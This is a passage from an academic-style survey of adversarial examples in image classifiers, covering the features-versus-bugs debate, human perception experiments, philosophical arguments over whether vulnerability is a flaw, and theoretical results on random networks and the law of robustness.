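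The fixed-target result is more striking because a network that learned from the visible shapes in the training images would have misclassified real photographs. The new network could only have learned to recognise real deer from what the attack had added to pictures of cats. At least some of these perturbations therefore contain patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs of the target class, and a network can learn to classify new photographs from them. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, learning them would not have helped on real images.

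The experiment doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. It doesn't show how much an ordinary network depends on such patterns when the images also contain clear shapes that match the labels, or whether using the patterns is a flaw.

Predictive features that people ignore may explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If two networks learn the same fragile patterns from similar data, reversing those patterns will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. When the same designs were trained normally instead, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled those that learned the most from the fixed-target images.

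### Objections and replies

The online journal Distill published comments on these experiments in August 2019. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduced them. In one comment, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) presented adversarial examples that don't fit the explanation.

Nakkiran's attack pushes one network towards the target class while keeping a separate group of similarly trained networks predicting the original class. The resulting images fool the first network but don't transfer to others. When he relabelled them with their target classes and trained a new network on them, it did not learn to classify real images. These adversarial examples therefore do exploit quirks of one network.

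Ilyas and colleagues accepted this in a later version of their paper. They wrote that they had shown non-robust features to be a cause of vulnerability, but not the only cause. Even without the accidents, a network would still be vulnerable as long as useful non-robust features exist and training doesn't discourage their use. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of transfer, because the perturbations that didn't transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing.

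Another worry was that an attack towards "truck" might slightly strengthen features that people do recognise in trucks, and that the new network might learn from those. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that, with random targets, these leaked robust features could account for a small amount of the test accuracy.

A control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used an adversarially trained network to guide the attack, which should change mainly robust features. With random targets, accuracy was 25.2%, compared with 63.3% for the original version. With fixed targets, it was 5.8%, because the new network learned the visible shapes together with their wrong labels. Leakage therefore can't easily explain the 43.7% accuracy they got with fixed targets when an ordinary network guided the attack.

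Information about the correct labels also enters the new dataset by design, because the network that guides the attack learned from them. In this respect the experiment resembles distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. But here the second network can learn about the correct classes only through small perturbations, and what it learns has to work on real photographs.

Goh also found a gap in the definitions. A useful robust feature added to a useless fragile one can count as a useful non-robust feature, even though only the robust part is predictive. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but pointed out that such combinations can't explain their results, because an attacker would alter only the useless part, and a network trained on that part would fail on real images. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) credited the discussion with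 refining their understanding, for instance by making useful non-robust features visible.

### Features that help only when labels are given

All of these experiments used supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* whether non-robust features also help networks that learn without labels. They tested three training methods. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar internal representations to different versions of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden parts of a picture, and in diffusion, it removes added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's representations and measured its accuracy on real test images.

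Li and colleagues trained networks on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, made as Ilyas and colleagues had described, and divided each accuracy by the accuracy after training on the original images. Under contrastive learning, this ratio was 0.79 for the robust version and 0.43 for the non-robust one. The lowest ratios across all four training methods, including supervised learning, were 0.79 and 0.31. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, and that a feature should be called truly useful only if it helps under every method.

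That is a stricter definition than the original, which requires only a correlation with the label. Training without labels does little to make a network learn a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting them. The low ratios are therefore compatible with the patterns being predictive, but they are evidence against treating the patterns as equivalent to shapes and textures, which helped under every method.

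In the same experiments, Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. If shared features cause transfer, networks must share a training method as well as data to learn those features.

### Telling features from bugs

By 2019 researchers knew that both kinds of adversarial example exist, but not how common each kind is. Crawford and colleagues proposed a way to measure this. They call an adversarial example a bug if it doesn't work by adding or removing predictive features of the data. Networks that start from different random weights usually learn similar boundaries from the same data, so a real feature should affect all of them, and a bug only one.

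For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design and training procedure but different random starting weights. They averaged the four networks' probabilities for the original image and again for the attacked image, then calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages, which is zero when they are identical. They divided this distance by its average for pairs of clean images from the original and target classes to get a score. A score near 1 means the attack changed the four networks' probabilities about as much as replacing the image with a real one from the target class would, and a score near 0 means it barely changed them.

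The following table gives results on CIFAR-10 for a targeted PGD attack with 100 steps. The last column is the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.1, which are probably bugs.

| Network | ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy | Probable bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary training | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary training | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
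| Ordinary training | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial training | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial training | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

With the smallest budget, most successful attacks on the ordinary network were bugs. At the usual budget of 8/255, nearly all successful attacks changed features that the other networks also used.

The bugs were still there at the larger budget. A perturbation that fits within 1/255 also fits within 8/255, so an image with a bug inside the smaller budget still has it inside the larger one. PGD follows the steepest gradient, and with a larger budget it apparently moves towards shared features. The table therefore describes only what a standard attack finds, not everything that an attacker could use.

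The score also depends on the assumption that whatever several networks share is a feature of the data, but networks of the same design could share a defect. Crawford and colleagues therefore looked for another difference between the two groups. During training, they had randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the images, which teaches a network to use features that survive such changes. An adversarial example that relies on those features should survive the changes too.

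They attacked test images with a budget of 16/255 and then applied the same random changes. Of the ordinary adversarial examples, 95% kept the target label. Of the examples made with Nakkiran's method, which is meant to prevent transfer, 86% went back to the original label and only 4% kept the target. The two groups thus differ in a property that the ensemble doesn't measure, although Crawford and colleagues expect many examples to fall between them.

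Training can also remove bugs while leaving the fragile features in place. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, reduced the share of probable bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average change needed to alter the network's shared features stayed at about 3 steps out of 255 per pixel value, the same as after ordinary training, compared with about 13 steps after adversarial training.

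### Why the filtered dataset gives little protection

Ilyas and colleagues tested their filtered, "robust" dataset against small ℓ2 attacks. Later tests with ℓ∞ attacks gave worse results. Li and colleagues trained a network with labels on such a dataset and measured an accuracy of 12.4% under AutoAttack at 4/255. When they used the dataset to train encoders by each of the four methods, the worst encoder reached 0.23%. Crawford and colleagues compared three networks on CIFAR-10.

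| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 3/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, on the filtered images | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

The filtered images gave real protection against the smaller attack but almost none at the standard budget. Li and colleagues inferred that robust features alone aren't enough, and that some of the vulnerability must come from the model rather than the data.

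Crawford and colleagues first suspected bugs, but only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 had scores below 0.1. The other successful attacks changed features that similarly trained networks shared. Crawford's team then used the network trained on filtered images to produce another filtered dataset. If that network had learned robust features, the new images should have resembled the pictures whose labels they carried. But they mostly resembled their random starting images, as they do when the filter is an ordinary network.

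Non-robust features had therefore come back. Crawford and colleagues suggest that a robust feature can be made up of many fragile ones, so a new network can learn the fragile parts without combining them in the robust way. Their return weakens the claim that vulnerability is mainly a property of the dataset, because filtering the images doesn't determine which features a network will learn from them. It doesn't affect the relabelling experiment, whose result doesn't depend on a purely robust dataset.

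### Useful on which images?

A feature's usefulness depends on the images used to measure it. If fragile patterns are specific to one way of collecting images, they should help on test images from the same source and fail when conditions change. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested this on five sets of small medical images in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*.

They first repeated the relabelling experiment with random targets and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The new networks did much better than chance on all five sets. They reached 59% on tissue samples, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. (These figures are averages of the accuracy for each class, so that common classes don't dominate.)

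Mouton and colleagues then compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. They tested both kinds of network on clean images and on copies corrupted by noise, blur, changes in contrast and similar alterations. The gap between the two kinds was especially large on two of the image sets.

| Images | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
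|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue samples | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points across the five sets. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points on all but the chest X-rays. The fragile patterns are thus predictive in the original sense, but much of their value depends on the test images coming from the same source in the same condition. However, the corruptions were artificial, and adversarial training may help against noise and blur for other reasons. Images from a different hospital would be a better test.

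Fragile patterns might also mislead a network on some unaltered images, since a feature that is right on average can be wrong in a particular case. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network was right and the adversarially trained one wrong on 10.0% of them, and the reverse was true on 4.3%, so the ordinary network was more accurate overall.

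They attribute the 4.3% to fragile patterns that contradict the correct label. Removing fine detail from these photographs let the ordinary network classify 31.8% of them correctly, and slight cropping also corrected some answers. But they had selected photographs that the network got wrong, so any change could only raise its accuracy from zero. When they cropped 2% from the edges of all the photographs, 738 of the 2,140 in this group left it and 873 others joined. One would expect this if many of them lie near a decision boundary.

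The group also varied greatly with the network design. Two ordinary networks trained from different random weights would also disagree on some photographs, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many. Without that comparison, we can't use the 4.3% to estimate how often fragile features mislead a network on clean images.

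## Whether people are fooled too, and what would count as a flaw

An altered photograph of a cat counts as a cat because people still see one. This standard assumes that the alteration doesn't affect people, and a 2018 theorem by Fawzi and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that. That year, researchers also began to test people on images designed to fool networks.

### Brief glimpses

Nobody can compute the gradients of a brain, so Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether perturbations made to fool neural networks would also fool people (*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 2018). They made perturbations that fooled ten ImageNet networks at once, because such perturbations are more likely to fool other classifiers. They also gave the networks a first layer that blurred the image as the eye does, so the attack couldn't depend on detail that people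 can't see.

Each of 38 people saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns that cut short further processing. They then chose between two answers, such as cat or dog. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32 steps out of 255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. People could see the changes, but with unlimited time they generally still named the original object.

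Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested each perturbation upside down. An inverted perturbation has the same size and texture, but it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for an airplane altered towards "dog". They picked the attacker's target more than half the time for all three pairs of classes.

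The effects were small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes what is probably the same experiment, since the design and number of people match. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial perturbations than with inverted ones. When 50 other people had unlimited time to look at the cats and dogs, they made errors on 13.5% of the attacked images and 8.9% of the controls. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from perturbations that covered useful parts of the animal.

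Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for why people resist adversarial examples better when they have more time. Connections that carry signals backwards and sideways in the visual cortex may correct the first impression, and the networks had no such connections. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that an attacker can't find using this kind of network.

### Guessing the machine's answer

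Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can work out how a network labelled an image. They told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the label. Each picture stayed on the screen until the participant answered. Most of the experiments used images with no natural original, including the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, so there was no perturbation budget. Others used digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and 3D objects with altered textures.

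Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated the average agreement from the same data.

| Images and choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
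| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Eight images like television static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. Someone who matches the network on 2 of 48 images is above chance, and Dujmović and colleagues calculated that this method would give 45% agreement among blindfolded people. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched the network on half the images.

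Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were eliminating labels by colour or rough shape. For a picture of a glowing orange curve, which the network classified as a volcano, they offered "volcano" with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could all look like that. They did the same for nine other pictures. Agreement with the network was 28.5%, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random and 25% expected from guessing. They also generated their own static-like images, and people matched none of them to the network's label more often than chance.

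For 20 images on which ten networks largely agreed, two networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person did so only about 10% of the time when the alternative labels shared visible features with the image. People can evidently recognise some of what a network responds to, but this is far from seeing the image as the network classifies it.

Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in Goodfellow and colleagues' altered panda. They argued that such cases may show only that eyes are less precise than digital input, and may have little to do with how people recognise objects.

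### Small perturbations without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues tested perturbations closer in size to those networks usually face, between 2 and 16 steps out of 255. In their most informative experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. The photograph might show an omelette, with one copy altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People were asked to choose the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. A preference for the sharper or less distorted copy would not depend on the question, so it couldn't produce a bias towards the attacker's target for both questions.

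People were slightly more likely than chance to choose the copy that the attack predicted. With changes of at most 2 steps, they chose it on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. The human bias grew with the size of the perturbation, but even at 16 steps people made few errors when they only had to name the object.

These results fit Veerabadran and colleagues' conclusion that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same fine statistical patterns. The patterns influence human judgment so weakly that their effect appears only when the visible object doesn't help people choose between the two answers.

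### Larger changes found with robust networks

These perturbations came mainly from networks without strong adversarial training. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50 with those made on adversarially trained versions. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. The perturbations could have an ℓ2 length of up to 30, or about 20 steps out of 255 if spread evenly over the image. That limit is about five times the length of the longest perturbation allowed by the usual ImageNet budget.

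Perturbations from the ordinary network barely affected people. When the perturbations came from a network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, people failed to name the original category on about 90% of trials. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Random noise with the same ℓ2 norm has little effect on people, and blending in a real picture of the target category within the same limit didn't work either. Results changed little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

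Human categories are therefore easier to change than tests with random noise suggest, just as they are for networks. But people needed about twice as much perturbation as a separately trained robust network to reach the same rate of disruption. It is also unclear whether they made mistakes. If most people see a cat in the altered picture, and human judgment determines the label, then "cat" has become the right answer. (A changed true label also causes trouble in robustness benchmarks, where such pictures are called invalid adversarial images.)

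Gaziv and colleagues built on recordings from the primate visual cortex. In their summary, Guo and colleagues found in 2022 that individual recording sites were about as sensitive to adversarial perturbations as units in the corresponding layer of an adversarially trained network. The network also predicted which tiny changes would strongly affect a site. However, the visual system combines responses from many sites to judge what is in a picture, so a perturbation aimed at one site may leave the animal's judgment unchanged.

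### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

If a robust network can guide changes that people notice, it must share some of their sensitivities, but it may still draw the boundaries between categories in different places. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained at 4/255 and searched for images on which two of them confidently disagreed.

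They made the images with BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. For each pair of classifiers f and g, they chose two classes A and B and looked for a picture x that minimised

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

The sum is close to zero only if f gives A a probability near 1 and g does the same for B. The search used an evolutionary method that needs no gradients. It repeatedly sampled lists of numbers, scored the resulting pictures, and shifted its sampling towards lists whose pictures had lower sums.

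The study used eight classes, including lion, race car and container ship, which gives 56 ordered pairs. It compared six pairs of classifiers and used the three most controversial pictures for each combination of class pair and classifier pair, 1,008 images in total. Sixty people each judged 168 of them with no time limit. They chose between the two classifiers' labels and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often each classifier matched an individual person's answer on the images built to expose that classifier.

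| Classifier | Robust accuracy on ImageNet, 4/255 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |

Each person's answer matched the majority answer of the nine other people who saw the same image 85.0–86.8% of the time, so the pictures weren't simply ambiguous. When people said they were certain, their answers matched the majority of the others on at least 92.6% of trials, but matched the classifiers on only 48.0–52.6%.

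The four figures average 50% because of the experiment's design. For each image, two classifiers give different labels and people must choose one of the two, so every answer agrees with one classifier and disagrees with the other. The average on such images would still be 50% if all four classifiers agreed with people on 99% of ordinary photographs.

But the design does allow one classifier to agree with people consistently. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, with as much variation between individuals as in the real data. That classifier matched 85.5–87.9% of their answers on images built to expose it. None of the four classifiers came close to that rate with real people, so none has categories that match human ones throughout the space the search explored.

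The search looked for extreme cases, so the results don't measure how often robust classifiers disagree with people on ordinary pictures. It also favoured images that exploit the individual quirks of the targeted classifiers. Each classifier agreed with people on 64.6–72.0% of the images built using the other three classifiers.

A better comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the images. On average, they matched an individual person's answer 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap is strong evidence that these classifiers differ from people more than people differ from each other on these images. The gap is probably still larger than it would be on unselected images. The search chose every image because two robust classifiers disagreed about it, not because people did, and images that are hard for those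 two classifiers may also be hard for others with similar training.

Among the 17 classifiers, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree better with people. The sample is small, but there is good reason not to expect a strong link, because adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of real photographs, while the generated pictures could be any image BigGAN can produce.

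### The case that nothing is wrong

The human experiments leave a large difference to explain. Someone who thinks that the difference is not the network's fault could argue as follows.

1. The patterns that an attacker alters are real. They occur in unaltered images and predict the labels of new ones.
2. Drawing conclusions from predictive evidence is sound inference.
3. People miss these patterns because their eyes or brains are limited. When a network and a person disagree about an altered image, the mismatch therefore reflects human limits.

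The argument's first step is true of some adversarial examples, as the relabelling experiments showed. It isn't true of attacks that exploit a quirk of one network, so the argument can't cover those attacks.

A pattern can also be predictive without being a property of the thing in the picture. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, compares some of the patterns to lens flares, the bright spots that appear when strong light scatters inside a camera. A flare is good evidence of a nearby light source, but no object in the scene has the flare's shape. Because such artefacts predict well, successful prediction can't distinguish them from real features that only a machine can detect. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of these artefacts for deep networks to make that distinction.

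Buckner connects the second step to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far supports "emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "emeralds are green", yet the two lead to different predictions about emeralds after that date. So we can't use past success to decide which pattern to rely on. The philosopher W. V. Quine replied that evolution has given people a sense of which similarities are useful. Buckner points out that Quine's reply justifies trusting the patterns people notice, but doesn't show that other patterns will fail. In a field such as protein folding, progress might depend on features that nobody can grasp.

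The shape of a truck and a faint pattern may both predict "truck" in the training photographs, but in an attacked image they predict different labels.

An attacker can change how strongly a pattern indicates a class. Suppose that half of all pictures are trucks and half are cats, and that a pattern appears in 90% of the trucks and 10% of the cats. A picture with the pattern then has a 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, probability of being a truck. If an attacker adds the pattern to every cat picture, the probability drops to 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or 47%. The 90% estimate was right for the original pictures, but a classifier that still gives it after the attack is badly wrong. Someone who expects attacks should give the pattern less weight from the start. Patterns can also lose value without an attacker, as happened when noise and blur removed much of the value of fragile patterns in Mouton and colleagues'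 medical images.

One difficulty with the third step is that limited eyesight explains only part of the mismatch. Dujmović and colleagues point to attacks that change the colour of a picture or the pose of an object. People easily see these changes but ignore them. The same method of generating images also produced some that people could match to the network's label and others that they couldn't, which would be odd if eyesight were the main cause.

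The other difficulty is that human judgment partly defines the task. A network classifying ImageNet photographs is supposed to give the labels people would give. If it calls a picture of a cat "guacamole" because of a pattern that people can't see, the label is still wrong. Elsayed and colleagues contrast this with deciding whether a number is prime, where the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion and a person in a hurry may well be wrong.

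A network may correctly detect pneumonia in an X-ray from a pattern that no radiologist can see. Changing the pixels until the network reports pneumonia, however, doesn't change the patient's lungs. The limits of human vision can explain why a radiologist missed a useful pattern in the original X-ray, but they can't make the network's answer to the altered one correct.

### Three kinds of fault

Whether vulnerability is a flaw depends on what we expect of the network. A network has a statistical fault if it makes more errors than necessary on the kind of input it was trained for. The objection is right that fragile patterns usually aren't a fault in this sense, since they tend to raise accuracy on unaltered images. Quirks of a single network may not be faults either if ordinary images almost never trigger them.

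A specification failure occurs when the training goal leaves out something the designers wanted. A network that uses fragile patterns does what ordinary training rewards. But designers usually also want the network's answer to stay the same if the object hasn't changed, and the training goal doesn't include this.

Adding a perturbation budget to the goal fixes only part of the problem. In the 2019 Distill discussion, Gilmer and Hendrycks argued that researchers had defined robustness too narrowly, as resistance to tiny perturbations. A network that relies on superficial patterns can also fail in fog or blur, which change an image more than a small budget allows.

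The budget can also be too large. In 2020, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues described the opposite fault, excessive invariance, in which a network ignores changes that people notice. If someone turns a handwritten 3 into an 8 by changing 15 pixels from 0 to 1, the change has an ℓ2 length of √15, or about 3.9. A network trained to keep its answer within a distance of 4 of the original would have to call the new digit a 3. It would count as robust on this image under the corrupted-instance definition but be wrong about what the image now shows. Excessive invariance becomes more likely as the budget grows. Gaziv and colleagues' pictures show that it can arise with photographs too, since a network that never changed its answer within an ℓ2 distance of 30 would ignore many changes that alter what people see.

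A network has a security weakness if someone can deliberately make it give a wrong answer, whatever the reason the attack works. Buckner describes patterned glasses, made by Sharif and colleagues in 2016, that caused a face-recognition network to identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. If a building used the network to control its doors, the glasses would be a security problem whether the pattern occurs in real photographs of her or exploits a quirk of the network. How serious the weakness is depends on who might attack, what they know about the network and what they would gain.

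The human experiments also matter for security. Elsayed and colleagues noted that if people could resist a class of attacks, this would prove that resistance is possible, and engineers could look for the mechanism. If people were as vulnerable as networks, it might be wiser to design systems that stay safe when a classifier fails. With unlimited time, people resisted perturbations of 16 steps, twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget and four times the usual ImageNet one. But every attack on them was a transfer attack, computed from a network's gradients. Mądry and colleagues' robust network also looked almost immune to attacks made on an ordinary network, but it was more vulnerable to attacks that used its own gradients, a test nobody has been able to run on a person.

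## From 2020: what theory says about network size

From 2020, theorists proved that networks with random weights, which have never seen any data, also have adversarial examples, so predictive patterns in the data can't be the only cause. Others asked how many parameters a network needs to fit its training data without steep changes in its output, and whether ordinary training finds a robust network when one exists.

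### Networks before training

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied ReLU networks with random weights, as they are before training, that sort inputs into two classes by the sign of a single output. They proved that for most of these networks, moving an input by a tiny fraction of its length can change the answer. Because an untrained network's answers are arbitrary, the moved inputs are adversarial examples only under the prediction-change definition.

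The perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and d is the number of values in it. This is about 1.8% of the input's length for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and about 0.26% for one the size of an ImageNet image. The theorems leave constants unspecified, so these figures give only the order of magnitude.

A linear classifier with random weights w shows why the distance from an input x to the decision boundary is typically about ‖x‖/√d. That distance is |w·x|/‖w‖. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere lies close to its equator, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given input. The score |w·x| is therefore typically only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, and dividing by ‖w‖ gives ‖x‖/√d.

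*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that a wide network with one hidden layer behaves in the same way. They scaled the input to a length of √d, so that a typical input coordinate has a size of about 1. Their argument has four steps.

1. The output is a sum of many terms with random signs, divided by the square root of their number, so its typical size is about 1.
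2. The gradient of the output with respect to the input also has a length of about 1.
3. The gradient barely changes within a distance much shorter than √d. If the hidden units use a smooth function instead of the ReLU, moving a distance of 1 changes the gradient by only about 1/√d.
4. A step of length 1 along the gradient therefore changes the output by about 1, as it would in a linear function. A step of this order is enough to reverse the output's sign.

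With ReLUs, the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, but few units switch within such a short distance. Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorems as confirming the linear explanation of 2014, which is fair for random networks. However, in the trained networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured, the gradient changed greatly along the path of a one-step attack, so training seems to remove much of this linearity.

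Making an untrained network wider doesn't protect it. Daniely and Schacham had assumed that each layer is much narrower than the one before. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) made the much weaker assumption that no layer is exponentially wider than another, and proved that one gradient step still produces an adversarial example at any fixed depth. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) removed the remaining limits on width.

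Extreme depth removes the adversarial examples, but it also makes the network useless. Each wide random ReLU layer reduces the angle between its inputs. By the formula that Bartlett and colleagues use, two perpendicular inputs are about 71 degrees apart after one layer, 60 after two and 53 after three. They proved that a sufficiently wide network with at least d³ layers will probably give almost the same output for all inputs of the same length. For CIFAR-10 images, d³ is about 29 billion.

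### Random convolutional networks

Many image networks are convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) extended the result to these networks with a different proof. Each position in the input holds a list of numbers called channels, such as red, green and blue values. The proof considers all the copies of an input made by rotating every list in the same way. The first layer's random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so the original is no more likely to be safe than any other copy. If both answers are common among the copies, concentration of measure implies that nearly every copy is close to one with the opposite answer.

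This theorem requires d, the number of channels at each position, to be large. A colour photograph has only three channels, so the theorem doesn't cover networks that take photographs as input. The proof also doesn't provide a way to find the perturbation.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, filled part of this gap. They proved that one gradient step is enough, with a length of about ‖x‖ divided by the square root of the total number of input values, which is essentially the shortest possible. Their proof applies to smooth versions of the ReLU but not to the ReLU itself. It also requires that the number of channels not grow much from layer to layer, but image networks commonly go from three channels to dozens in their first layer.

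### What random networks leave unexplained

An untrained network has learned no predictive features, so adversarial examples can exist without such features. Daniely and Schacham's theorem also holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which some other classifier is robust. Here the cause of adversarial examples is the network, not the geometry of the inputs as in the 2018 theorems.

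These results match some of what people observe in trained networks. Bubeck and colleagues point out that, with ReLUs, a single direction that depends only on the weights can replace the gradient, so random networks have universal perturbations. But random networks give no reason to expect adversarial examples to transfer from one network to another. Two networks with independent random weights have nearly perpendicular gradients, so a step that changes one output by 1 changes the other by only about 1/√d. Trained networks share adversarial examples, so training must align their weaknesses. One way this could happen is that the networks learn the same predictive patterns, as in Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiments.

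Daniely and Schacham also trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to tell even from odd MNIST digits. They scaled each image vector to a length of 28 and attacked 1,000 images. Most attacks succeeded at a distance of a few units, which roughly agrees with the theory for random networks, which predicts distances on the order of 1. However, an attack on learned features could produce similar distances.

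### The law of robustness

The number of parameters matters more once a network has to fit data. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a network with p parameters that fits n training examples, each with d values. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how closely the network fits, they proved that its Lipschitz constant L satisfies

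L ≥ √(nd/p)

About n parameters are usually enough to fit n examples. The law implies that fitting them smoothly, with L around 1, takes about d times as many.

Suppose the inputs have length about 1 and the labels are +1 and −1. An attacker has to change the output by 1 to bring it to zero, which takes a perturbation of length at least 1/L. With p ≈ nd, the law allows L ≈ 1, in which case the perturbation has to be at least about as long as the input. With p ≈ n, L is at least √d, so the guaranteed minimum perturbation is at most 1/√d, the same scale as in random networks.

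The theorem rests on three assumptions.

- The labels are partly random, and the network fits them more closely than the true rule would. It must therefore have memorised some of the noise.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure: a function with a small Lipschitz constant has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. A mixture of several such groups of inputs is also allowed.
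- The weights aren't enormous, and a small change in them changes the output only slightly.

The proof is short if the labels are random and the network must fit them exactly.

1. Choose one function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. Its outputs cluster around a single value, so it can't be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. For at least one of the two labels, the chance that it gives the right output is at most about exp(−d/L²).
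2. Both labels occur often among the n independent examples, so the chance that the function fits all of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithms.
4. The chance that any of them fits is then at most exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

Without noise in the labels, the law could fail, because the true rule might be a smooth function that a small network can represent. The law also doesn't apply if training stops before the network starts to fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke see support for this in Rice and colleagues' finding that early stopping helps in adversarial training.

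Compressing a large network doesn't avoid the law. Bubeck and Sellke showed that training a small network to imitate a large one improves the bound by only a logarithmic factor. If most of the weights are zero, the number of nonzero weights essentially replaces p in the bound. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) studied how much of the law holds without the isoperimetry assumption.

### How large is large enough?

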